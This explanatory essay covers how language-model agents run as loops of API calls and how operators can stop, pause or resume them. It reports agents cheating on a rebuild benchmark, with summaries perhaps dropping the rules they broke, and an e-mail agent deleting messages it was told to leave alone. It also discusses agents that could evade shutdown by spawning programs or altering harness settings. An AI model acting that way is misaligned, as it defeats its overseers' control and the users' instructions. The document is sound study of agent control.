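# Language-model agents as loops of API calls, and how they can be stopped

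## The parts of an agent: model, harness, tools and operator

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model. Each call returns text. When that text contains a request for an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, other software carries out the action and puts the result into the next call. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and fix code, work this way, and so do agents that sort e-mail, answer customers or file expense claims.

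An agent can delete files, send messages and spend money while nobody is watching its individual actions, so it matters whether and how quickly a person can stop it. That depends on how the agent's parts fit together and who runs each of them.

### A function from text to text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of fixed values, called parameters, that are set during training. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for one entry in a vocabulary of words and pieces of words. For an input x₁, …, xₙ, the function gives p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. The reply grows one token at a time until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches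 a length limit. Running a trained model on an input is called inference, and from the outside it takes in text and returns text.

The largest models need more specialised hardware than most people or firms own, so most users send their text over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its servers. The request must follow the provider's API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. One request and its reply make up one API call. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the API usually takes in and returns text, hiding the conversion into tokens and back.

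In this arrangement, the model cannot act. It only returns text to the program that sent the request. If that text contains a command to delete a folder and the program merely displays it, as early chatbots did, the folder is not deleted. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a business traveller who wants her receipts submitted: "Without tools, Claude can read the receipt but not file it."

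### What the harness and the tools add

The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, sends the API call, runs the actions that the reply requests, and then either calls again or stops. It is ordinary code. Nobody trains it, and a programmer can read it line by line. OpenAI, for example, publishes the source of the Codex harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the harness as a translator that turns the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes of those actions back into inputs.

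The term "harness" has no settled meaning. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, "scaffold", for the software that gives the model its tools and memory. Anthropic has used "harness" in two senses within a week. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, it means the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, while *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes the loop, the tools and the management of the model's input. The wider sense is more useful for questions about stopping because it covers all the software that determines whether another call is sent.

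A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model. With each call the harness sends a list of the tools on offer, and each entry has a name, a description in plain English and the arguments the tool takes. The most powerful tool in Codex is the shell, which runs any command one could type at a terminal; its arguments include the command itself, the folder to run it in and a time limit. When a model "asks" for a tool, it has produced text in an agreed format that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The harness recognises the format and runs the corresponding code. (Reid and colleagues attach the same caution to words like "plan" and "reason": they describe a pattern in the output and imply nothing about human-like understanding behind it.)

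An agent's tools can run in different places. Bolin's account of Codex lists the shell, which runs on the user's own machine, alongside tools the user has added through MCP servers, which are programs that connect a model to outside services under a shared standard. Codex can also offer a web search that runs on the provider's side, through OpenAI's API. Codex puts its shell inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, but the sandbox covers only that shell. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

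A small example shows what each part does. Suppose a programmer has written a function that counts the days between two dates, and a test, which is a short program that checks whether the function gives the right number. The test fails, so she types "fix the failing test" into a coding agent on her laptop.

The harness adds a description of her working folder and a list of tools to her four words, and sends everything to the provider, whose servers run the model. The model's reply requests a shell command that runs the test. The harness runs the command on the laptop and sends the error message back in a new call. In later replies, the model requests the contents of the file, then a change to one line, then another run of the test. The model diagnosed the fault and wrote every command, but the harness changed the file, on the programmer's laptop and with her permissions. If she had set the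 harness to wait for her approval before each edit, the faulty line would have stayed in place until she approved the change.

### Who runs which part

Several parties can have control over an agent. The user gives it the task. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the harness and decides which tools the model may request and which actions need a person's consent. The provider answers the API calls. The owner of the machine on which the tools run can switch it off or disconnect it, whatever the other parties want.

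In the example, the programmer is the user, the operator and the owner of the machine. She is the operator because she runs the harness, even though she did not write it. Other arrangements divide these roles differently.

| Arrangement | User | Operator | Provider | Owner of the machine with the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a programmer's laptop | the programmer | the programmer | a model company | the programmer |
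| Customer-service agent of a shop | a customer | the shop | a model company | the shop, or a cloud company it rents from |
| Coding agent that a model company hosts | the programmer | the model company | the model company | the model company, or a cloud company it rents from |
| Open-weight model on a programmer's own computer | the programmer | the programmer | the programmer | the programmer |

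The last row needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, but little extra software. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* points out that the Codex harness works with any model behind the same API format, including one on the user's own hardware. Bolin confirms that users can change the address Codex sends its calls to. So the same harness may depend on an outside company or on nobody but the user, and the screen would look much the same either way.

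The operator and the provider share control even within a single API call. With Codex, the operator's side writes the instructions and the tool list. The provider's server arranges these into the final input and adds its own system message, which the model is supposed to give the highest priority. The provider therefore has some influence over how the model behaves in every agent built on its API, but it doesn't see the agent as a whole. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably tell which requests to its public API belong to the same session. It can follow entire sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but it had to study its customers' agents one tool call at a time.

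### From ReAct to coding agents

The loop is only a few years old in its present form. In October 2022 a group at Princeton and Google, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, joined two lines of research that had mostly run apart. One had models write out their reasoning before an answer, a method known as chain-of-thought. The other had models generate actions. In the group's notation, the model at step t receives a context

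cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

which is everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far, and produces the next action aₜ. Their addition was to let an "action" also be a thought, a piece of text that changes nothing in the outside world but joins the context and so shapes what comes next.

They did this without retraining the model, which was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Instead, they put a handful of worked examples written by people into its input, each a chain of thought, action and observation. For questions of fact, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Even this early loop could end in two ways, because the model could choose to finish or the program around it could stop it at a step limit. The limit was seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, since more steps brought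 no improvement.

ReAct improved results on some tasks but not all. It was right 60.9% of the time when checking claims against Wikipedia, compared with 56.3% for chain-of-thought alone. On questions that needed facts from several pages, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. Yao and colleagues found one failure peculiar to the method, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In a text game set in a simulated household, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points above that of systems trained on thousands of examples.

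Auto-GPT made the idea widely known. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user gave the program a name, a role and up to five goals, and it split these into smaller tasks and called GPT-4 through OpenAI's API for each one. It became hugely popular on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it worked rather badly. Like ReAct, it got stuck repeating itself. Each repeated step cost money because it required another API call, at no less than three cents per thousand input tokens and six cents per thousand output tokens.

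Until this point, a harness had to extract the requested action from free text, and a model that strayed from the format could break the loop. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with extra training to request functions in a strict machine-readable format. A developer could describe a function to the model, such as one that looks up a city's weather, and the model would reply with the arguments when the question called for it. In *OpenAI*, a blog note published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that this was in effect ReAct built into the API. He also explained that the model returns a description of the function to call, and the developer's own code executes it and passes back the result. OpenAI advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world consequences, such as sending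 an e-mail or making a purchase. The API did not enforce this, so whoever wrote and ran the harness decided whether to ask the user, and that is still largely the case.

After that, agents mostly lacked competence. Reid and colleagues say they have improved rapidly since late 2024 largely because companies began training models with rewards for completing tasks whose results a program can check. Software suits this training unusually well because code either passes its tests or fails them, and errors show up quickly. Coding agents were therefore the first to become everyday tools. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. By early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls on Anthropic's public API. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent use has more than doubled since late 2025.

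Most stretches of unattended work are still short. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from a user's message until the agent finishes or something interrupts it, and half of all turns take about 45 seconds or less. However, the longest one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes in early January 2026, and in September Anthropic described dozens of agents that spent 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The hours in the often-quoted estimates from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, refer to how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long an agent runs.

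Even those 11 days consisted of separate calls, each sent by a harness that somebody was running. If a model computes only when a harness calls it, is stopping an agent as simple as not calling the model?

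## How one task runs, call by call

The answer depends on what passes between the harness and the model in each call, and on who keeps the record of the task in between. Without its error handling, the loop at the centre of an agent looks roughly like this:

```
transcript = [set-up messages, the user's message]
repeat:
    reply = call_model(instructions, tool_list, transcript)
    add reply to transcript
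    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user
        stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)
        add result to transcript
```

The model runs only in the third line, and the harness does everything else. This loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, though most harnesses add other stopping conditions, such as the step limit in ReAct.

### A diagram for a README

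Bolin follows one small job through Codex. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. On the user's machine, Codex builds a request whose three main fields are general instructions, the tool list and a list of input items. OpenAI's server then adds a system message, so the model's input comes from several sources.

| Part of the input, in order | Who writes it |
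|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server |
| Tool list | Codex, OpenAI's API (for web search) and any MCP servers the user has added |
| Instructions | OpenAI, which ships a text for each model with Codex, unless the user supplies another file |
| Permissions: what the shell's sandbox allows, and when to ask the user | Codex, from templates |
| Developer instructions (optional) | the user, in a settings file |
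| User instructions (optional) | the user or the project's programmers, in files such as AGENTS.md |
| Current folder and type of shell | Codex |
| The request itself | the user, at the keyboard |

Each item in the input list also has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The role doesn't reliably show who wrote the item. For example, Codex writes the item about the current folder but sends it with the role "user", the same role as the sentence the person typed.

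OpenAI's server streams the reply as small events while the model is still generating it. Codex shows the text fragments on screen as they arrive and keeps the completed items for later. The first reply in Bolin's example has two items. One holds the model's reasoning, mostly encrypted. The other, of type `function_call`, names the shell tool and includes the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file), the folder to run it in, and an identification number.

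Codex runs the command and writes a new item of type `function_call_output`. This item contains the text the command printed and the same identification number as the function call, so that the model can match the two. Codex then sends the second request, which contains eight items: the five input items from the first request, unchanged, followed by the reasoning, the function call and the output. The model has access only to the README text in that output, so if Codex had cut the file off after fifty lines, the model would have had only those fifty lines to work with.

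Later steps repeat the pattern, and the list grows each time. The turn ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call: "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." Codex then returns the cursor to the input box. In the example, the user complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Codex starts a new turn by adding the model's last message and the complaint to the list and sending everything again.

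Other harnesses run the same loop with different labels. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents, and its documentation page *Agent Loop* describes only two roles, user and assistant. Tool results go inside user messages, next to whatever the person wrote. Codex looks for a tool call in the reply, while Strands checks the "stop reason" attached to the reply. Strands calls the model again if the stop reason is "tool use" and returns the answer to the user if it is "end turn". When a tool fails, Strands passes the error to the model as a result and continues the loop, so the model can try something else.

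### Who keeps the transcript

According to Bolin's January 2026 account, every Codex request is stateless. It contains everything the model needs, so OpenAI's server can discard the conversation once it has replied. The harness keeps the transcript and resends all of it at every step. OpenAI's *Conversation state* shows the pattern in a few lines of code. The program adds each output to a list named `history`, adds the next message, and sends the list with storage switched off.

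Even then, Codex could have used an API option that lets a harness send the identifier of the previous response and has the server look up the earlier items. Bolin gives two reasons for avoiding this. Stateless requests are simpler for whoever runs the server, and some customers have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data.

The calls don't change the model's parameters, so the model carries nothing over from step 39 to step 40. Step 39 can affect step 40 only through the transcript and any files or other changes the agent has left behind.

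Part of this account is already out of date. Fixing one bug can take dozens of requests, and *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) explains that the server's handling of those requests became a bottleneck once the models got faster. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced about 65 tokens a second, while GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, running on specialised hardware, produces more than 1,000. According to InfoQ, OpenAI introduced a mode in February 2026 that keeps one connection open throughout a run. The harness sends only the new items and the identifier of the last response, and the server holds the rest in memory. By April most of Codex's traffic ran this way, and early users reported runs up to 40% faster.

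In OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, the server keeps a copy of the conversation only until the connection closes, which happens after 60 minutes at most. Unless the customer has also allowed OpenAI to store the responses, the harness then has to open a new connection and send the full input again, so it still needs its own transcript, or at least a compacted version.

According to Yu and Nathan, the first prototype of this mode went further and treated a complete run as one long response. Even so, the server's loop halted after each tool call, and the model could not take its next step until the harness sent a result. OpenAI abandoned the prototype because developers would have had to learn a more complicated format.

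A harness can also leave the transcript with the provider. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the customer turns this off. It also offers a "conversation" object that has no 30-day limit and that a program can resume from another device or job. Deleting the transcript from a laptop therefore doesn't delete the stored copy, and another program with the right credentials could continue the conversation from that copy, but only by sending a request.

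When OpenAI stores the transcript, the harness can send only the newest item at each call. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input every time, because they remain part of the model's input.

### The price of resending

Suppose a task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, tools and input, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of replies and tool results. The first call sends 5,000 tokens, the second 6,000, the third 7,000. With a start of S tokens and d new tokens per step, n calls send

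nS + d · n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. For 100 calls that is 500,000 + 4,950,000 = 5.45 million input tokens. The hundredth input is only 104,000 tokens long, so the harness has sent each token about 52 times on average.

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. A run of 200 calls would send 20.9 million tokens, nearly four times as many as a run of 100. Bolin acknowledges the problem and says Codex relies on prompt caching to deal with it.

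A model computes a set of intermediate values for each token of its input and uses them whenever it refers back to that token. These values depend only on the token itself and on what came before it, so if two inputs begin with the same 50,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same in both. OpenAI therefore keeps the values in a cache for a while after each call. When the next request begins in the same way, the server loads them and the model processes only what is new. According to Bolin, the cache makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

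On most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6, a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price when the server first stores it and 0.1 times the normal price whenever a later call reuses it. In the example, the server stores 104,000 tokens once each, which costs as much as 130,000 tokens at the normal price. The remaining 5,346,000 are repeats and cost as much as 534,600. The total is equivalent to about 665,000 tokens at the normal price, an eighth of the 5.45 million. Because repeats still add to the bill, 200 calls would cost about three and a half times as much as 100.

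All this requires that the beginning of the input stays exactly the same, because a change in one place makes the stored values useless from there on. An early version of Codex listed the tools from MCP servers in an inconsistent order, and that alone was enough to spoil the match. Switching to another model has the same effect. Codex therefore avoids editing what it has already sent. If the user tightens the sandbox or changes the approval settings halfway through a task, Codex leaves the old permissions message where it was and adds a new one at the end. The transcript then contains both, and the model has to go by the later one. (The message merely informs the model. The sandbox itself does the restricting.)

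A long pause can also make the next call more expensive. OpenAI keeps the cached values for at least 30 minutes by default. In the example, a 101st call made straight away would cost the equivalent of 11,650 tokens, but about 131,000 if the operator had paused the agent long enough for the cache to expire. Nothing else is lost, because the model can recompute the cached values from the transcript.

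### When the transcript no longer fits

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both the input and the reply. GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of a million. At 1,000 tokens a step, the example would fill the smaller window after fewer than 400 steps, and a single long file or error log can use up many steps' worth of tokens.

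Before that happens, most coding harnesses compact the transcript, replacing it with a shorter one. In Codex, users at first did this themselves by typing `/compact`, which sent the whole conversation to the model with instructions to summarise it. The summary became the input from then on. Codex now compacts the transcript automatically once the number of tokens passes a set limit. OpenAI's API returns a shorter list of items to use in place of the old one. The central item is encrypted, and OpenAI states that it is not meant for people to read.

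Compaction limits the growth in cost by shortening the transcript. But the new transcript no longer matches the cache, so the server has to process most of it from scratch. The more serious drawback is that the summary leaves things out, possibly including an instruction.

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, says this happened to her. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her e-mail so that it could suggest messages to archive or delete, and she told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and in a post that Willison quotes, she writes that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists the case as an attempt to delete her e-mails. The diagnosis is her own, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

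Her experience prompted an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a simulated inbox and the same sort of order, to suggest deletions but not to act until told. They ran 100 sessions, compacted each one when it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a short message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. Before compaction the agent deleted nothing in any session. Afterwards it deleted e-mails in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted e-mails in 13 sessions. The remaining deletions perhaps happened because the summary could also distort the task. In one session it had turned "suggest deletions" into a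 job of deleting spam and promotional mail.

### What summaries keep and what they drop

Wang and colleagues then tested many kinds of instruction that limit how a task may be done. They placed one instruction at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether it survived summarisation. On average, only 17% of the instructions did. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly small, and many of the conversations were stitched together from unrelated ones, which is harder than real use. When there were only 10,000 tokens of tool use to summarise, about 90% of the instructions survived.

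Larger models do better, but not reliably. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch without copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code and passing it off as new work. The first summary in a run dropped an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Each summary is written from the one before, so a dropped rule does not come back. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The models dropped rules even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

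Salle and colleagues found that the agents in their runs began cheating before the first compaction, so the cheating did not start because the agents had lost the rules. The researchers suggest that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, since a model that is already doing something forbidden has little reason to write the prohibition into its summary.

They also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which people had given 269 instructions before a compaction. Of these, 81% survived, far more than in the artificial tests. The summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what the software should do, but 36% of those about how the agent should work and 37% of those about what it should leave alone. An agent that has forgotten which feature it was building can often work it out from the half-finished code on the disk, but it can't recover an instruction to keep away from the payments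 folder that way unless somebody wrote the instruction in a file.

The loss is hard to notice for the same reason. In the benchmark tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same no matter when the harness compacted the transcript. The agent still does the task about as well, so a user who judges it by its results will see nothing wrong until it does something she had ruled out.

A harness can discard old messages instead of summarizing them. Strands Agents does this by default with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent messages. This avoids a distorted summary but is no better at preserving an instruction given at the start. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version that kept the five latest turns, and it preserved almost none of the instructions they had planted. It preserved 17.5% of the instructions that came from real programming tasks, since in some of those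 sessions the agent had repeated the instruction while working.

Keeping instructions out of the text that the harness compacts helps preserve them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) placed the same company rules, such as a ban on sending e-mail outside the company, in different parts of the context. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rules were in the system message, which the harness left intact, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when they were in a user's message. The test covered only three models and five tasks, but the mechanism is clear. The model received the system message at every call, whereas after compaction it received a rule from a user's message only if the summary included it. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of users' restrictions by having a separate program collect them and attach them to each summary.

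Even then, the rule is text, and the model may not follow it. A restriction in the harness's code never enters the transcript, so compaction cannot remove it. If Yue's harness had refused to run any deletion until she clicked a button, her e-mails would have stayed where they were even if the model had lost her instruction and requested the deletions.

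## Why the agent stops when the calls stop

A harness that stops calling the model receives no more tool calls. It may still be running one it has already received, but once that finishes, the agent does nothing more, even if the model would have made further tool calls. This is the main reason to think that agents of this kind are easy to stop.

### Who has made the argument

People could shut down an agent that misbehaves, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes as a natural objection to the view that AI threatens humanity's survival. The usual reply is that this may be harder than it looks, because an agent pursuing a goal can have a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad defines the "shutdown problem" as designing an agent that shuts down when requested, does not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

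A person can stop an agent that runs in a loop by acting on its harness, without having to ask the agent to stop. Thorstad's second requirement still matters, because an agent with a shell could start other programs or change its harness's settings, making the calls harder to cut off.

The forum post *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* comes closer to the version about loops. It is a dialogue about an experiment in which a user types that he needs to shut the model down, and the model consents. One speaker objects that this user hasn't tried to shut anything down. Someone who wanted to would clear the history, kill the process on the server or, with an agent like Auto-GPT, press Ctrl-C, the key combination that ends a program in a terminal. The dialogue is mainly about what such experiments measure, a narrower question than whether agents are easy to stop.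 Ctrl-C also only helps someone at the terminal. A customer talking to a shop's agent can close the chat window, but the harness runs on the shop's side and may keep going.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a related argument in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). The agents they discuss store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences, so a person or a simpler AI system can read a harmful plan and disable the agent. They add that because the model's parameters stay fixed while the agent runs, a model with a long-term scheme would have to write it into the agent's memory, where it would not be secret.

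Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is about noticing trouble early enough, and parts of it no longer hold. The model's parameters do stay fixed, but OpenAI encrypts parts of a Codex transcript, so the operator cannot read all of the model's input. They also assumed that nobody tells the model its outputs are driving an agent, but Codex includes more or less that information in the permissions message at the start of every conversation.

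### Five conditions

For the argument to work, five things have to be true.

1. The model computes nothing for the task between calls.
2. The model affects the world only through tools that other software runs.
3. Whoever stops the agent controls every route by which anything could call a model for the task.
4. Nothing that the agent has already started goes on acting.
5. Somebody decides to stop the agent in time.

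The first four conditions together guarantee that the agent causes no new effects after the operator cuts off its calls, and the fifth ensures that the stop comes early enough to be useful. After the cutoff, the model has no input to compute on, and it can act only through tools. A new tool call would require a new API call, and the operator has closed every route for one. An older action could still have an effect only if it was still running at the cutoff, which the fourth condition rules out.

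The logic is sound, but the conditions may not all hold for a given agent. The first condition and most of the second hold by construction. The other three depend on how someone has set up the agent.

The model does no computation on an agent's task between calls, because a function produces no output without an input. The provider's servers keep using the same parameters to answer other customers, but those calls don't contain the task's transcript, so they cannot move the task forward. Values cached from earlier calls are only stored numbers, so they cannot move it forward either.

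A harness can make calls that the user doesn't notice, for instance to summarise a long transcript. The agent still stops when all the calls stop, but it may be working while its screen shows no activity. According to GitHub's documentation, its command-line agent makes no hidden calls for planning, evaluation or checking whether the task is complete, and a user can count the calls in its log.

An agent affects the world only through tools and through people who act on its answers. The software that carries out the model's tool requests may not belong to the operator. When a provider runs a web search or code on its own servers, an action can take place before the operator's harness receives anything it could block. Stopping the loop also cannot prevent a person from acting on an answer they have already read.

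**Control of every route.** A programmer with one coding agent on her laptop meets this condition by closing one program. The condition is harder to meet when the agent has started sub-agents, each with its own loop, or when a scheduler starts the harness every hour. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a customer of its Managed Agents service defines the task and the tools, and Anthropic runs the loop on its own infrastructure. One session can contain several agents, each in its own thread. The customer can stop a single thread by naming it in an interrupt, or stop every thread they haven't archived by sending an interrupt that names none.

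There may be no such command when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents from several organisations interact. In the second kind, no organisation can act on the whole system by itself. A shop can stop its own purchasing agent, but if that agent has already sent a request to a supplier's agent, the supplier's loop keeps running.

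An agent can use a shell command to start a program that doesn't need the model, such as a web server or a script that deletes old files every night. Ending the loop leaves such a program running. Whether the agent could have started one depends on what its tools allowed.

Someone also has to decide to stop the agent in time. Even a stop that works perfectly doesn't help if the person who could use it is asleep. At the 65 tokens a second that GPT-5 produced, a 30-token shell command takes about half a second to generate. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes 0.03 seconds. Unless the harness waits for approval, it can run the command before anybody has read it. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that agent failures are distinctively risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

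### Stopping at three different moments

The result of a stop also depends on whether it arrives between two calls, while the model is generating a reply, or while a tool is running.

Between calls, nothing is running. The harness has added the last result to the transcript and can stop the agent by not sending the next request. In an unattended run this gap usually lasts a fraction of a second, so a person would rarely hit it by luck, but the harness can wait for it before stopping. Strands Agents has a cancel function that sets a signal inside the agent, for use when a user presses Stop, a time limit passes or the connection to the user drops. The gap is longest when the harness is waiting for a person's approval, which can leave the agent idle for a week.

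While the model is generating, the harness can close the connection and discard the unfinished reply. Nothing has happened in the outside world yet, provided the harness runs only complete tool calls. If the model was about to request the deletion of the folder `project/tmp` and the reply broke off after `project`, a harness that ran the fragment would delete the whole project. Formats like the one Codex uses mark each item as finished, so the harness can tell a complete request from a partial one.

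A finished item can arrive before the rest of the reply. If the model requests two commands in one reply, a harness may start the first while the model is still generating the request for the second. A programmer who presses Stop at that point interrupts both the model's generation and the first command.

An agent is hardest to stop while a tool is running. The model is idle then, so cutting it off has no immediate effect. The harness can also try to end the tool, and if the tool is a command on the same machine, it can usually kill the process. If the tool has sent a request to a bank or a mail server, the outcome depends on the software there. Some tools finish their work even after the harness has cancelled them.

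### What a closed connection does

Closing the connection doesn't always stop the model. In an ordinary, synchronous request, the harness keeps the connection open until the reply is complete, and closing it cancels the generation, according to OpenAI's *Background mode*. But some replies take several minutes, and connections fail, so OpenAI also lets a harness start a reply in the background, disconnect and collect the result later. A background reply keeps running when the connection drops, and the harness has to send a separate cancel request to end it. That request works only for replies started in background mode, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*.

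Other companies' practice varies. OpenRouter is a service that passes calls on to many providers. Its *Streaming* lists 24 providers that immediately stop both the model and the billing when the customer closes a streaming connection, and another 24 that let the model finish the reply and charge the customer for it. Whether a model stops depends on the host, so the same model can stop on one and keep running on another. Anthropic is on the first list, while AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service, which also offers Anthropic's models, is on the second.

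Google's *Background execution* covers whole agents as well as single replies. In this mode, a "managed agent" can run code, browse the web and direct sub-agents on Google's servers, while the customer's program handles all of this as one interaction.

| Type of request | When the connection closes | How the customer can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, synchronous | the reply stops | close the connection |
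| OpenAI, background | the reply continues | send a cancel request |
| Google, background | the reply or the whole agent continues | send a cancel request |
| Through OpenRouter, streaming, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, DeepSeek and 20 others | the reply stops | close the connection |
| Through OpenRouter, streaming, to Google, AWS Bedrock, Mistral and 21 others | the reply continues | no way through OpenRouter |
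| Through OpenRouter, not streaming | the reply continues | no way through OpenRouter |

When an agent's loop runs on the operator's machine, a reply that continues after the loop stops mostly just wastes money, because nobody receives the text and no harness runs the commands in it. But if the provider runs the tools or the loop, closing a laptop lid has no effect on the agent, which can go on calling tools while its user believes she has switched it off. To stop it, she has to send the provider an explicit command. In Managed Agents this is the `user.interrupt` event, which Anthropic's *Session event stream* defines as stopping the agent in the middle of its work.

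The customer also depends on the provider to carry out the command and report the result correctly. Google warns that the status may take a moment to change to "cancelled" because the server has to clean up. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected behavior in background responses API* on Microsoft's support site, reported cancelling a long background reply from GPT-4.1 within a second of starting it. The status changed to "cancelled", but a few minutes later it was "completed" and the full reply was there. This is one user's unconfirmed report from July 2025, and it involved a single reply with no tools. Still, anyone who cancels an agent on a provider's servers would do well to check the status again later.

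### What remains of a stopped agent

Once the calls have ended, the agent consists of a transcript, the harness's code and settings, and any files the tools have changed. The model stores nothing about the task. Anthropic built Managed Agents around this division. It separates the session, a log of every model call, tool call and result, from the harness that calls the model and the sandbox where the tools run, so Anthropic's engineers can replace any of the three without disturbing the others. The service can reconstruct a complete run from the log at any point.

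The operator can read such a record, apart from any encrypted parts, to find out what went wrong. She can also edit it, for example by removing the last ten steps or adding an instruction to leave the payments folder alone. At the next call the model will treat the edited version as the history of the task, since it has no other. Editing the record does not undo the agent's changes to files, though, so an agent that resumes from step 30 on a disk that reflects step 40 may be working from false assumptions.

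A harness resumes the agent by sending the transcript in a new call. Strands Agents has a built-in interrupt for this. When a tool or a check raises one, the loop ends and control returns to the user, and the agent continues from the same point after the user responds. The model receives the same text whether the pause lasted a second or a month, unless somebody adds the date.

Resuming is riskier if the stop came while a tool was running. Suppose an agent requests an e-mail with an invoice, the mail server accepts it, and the operator kills the harness before the confirmation arrives. The transcript now contains the request but no result, so it doesn't show whether the invoice went out. When the agent resumes, the model may request the e-mail again, and the customer would get two invoices. A well-designed harness would check the outbox first or tell the model that the outcome is unknown.

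Another person can also copy the transcript to a different computer and continue the agent there, with a different harness or another company's model. Encryption limits this a little because, according to Bolin, only OpenAI's servers can decrypt the stored reasoning. Another company's model would have to work without it, and might also lose most of the early history if the transcript had been compacted. Still, the readable messages and tool results are often enough to continue.

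Two people can also resume the same transcript at once, which produces two agents with the same history. Google prevents one form of this on its own servers by rejecting attempts to continue an interaction that is still running. No provider can prevent it when someone has copied the transcript to a disk.

### Compared with an ordinary program

A conventional program, such as one that calculates a company's payroll, runs continuously on one machine. That machine's working memory holds the program's intermediate results and its place in the code. If somebody kills the program halfway, this information disappears, and the program has to start over unless it had saved its progress.

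The harness is a program of this kind too, and its transcript would vanish in the same way if it existed only in memory. But coding harnesses generally save the transcript to disk as they go, and in any case they have to assemble everything the model needs for each call. An agent is therefore in a state to be resumed after every step, without anyone having planned for it. (The pauses between calls are not in themselves unusual. An operating system also pauses ordinary programs many times a second to let others run, but it resumes them automatically, from memory, on the same machine.)

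An agent that calls a provider depends on more than the payroll program does. It needs the computer running the harness, a network connection and the provider's servers, and the loop stops if any of them fails. If an open-weight model runs on the same computer as the harness, the agent doesn't need the connection or the provider, so somebody has to stop it on that computer.

An operator who interrupts a reply loses at most about 15 seconds of the model's work, at 1,000 tokens a step and 65 tokens a second. She may also have to pay to refill the cache if she waits too long before resuming. She can therefore stop the agent on a weak suspicion, read the transcript and let it continue if nothing is wrong. The exception is work that is dangerous to leave half done. If she stops the agent while it is moving a database from one format to another, the company may be left with a database that neither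 the old software nor the new can read.

Restarting is just as easy, and the operator doesn't have to do it. With the transcript and access to a model, a colleague who finds the task unfinished can resume it with one command, and so can a script that restarts failed jobs. Cancelling a run on Google's servers leaves its record in place, and the customer has to send a separate request to delete it. Even if someone deletes every copy of the transcript, a new agent can start from the original request and the half-finished files, so it often has to redo only part of the work.

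## What ends the loop without a person

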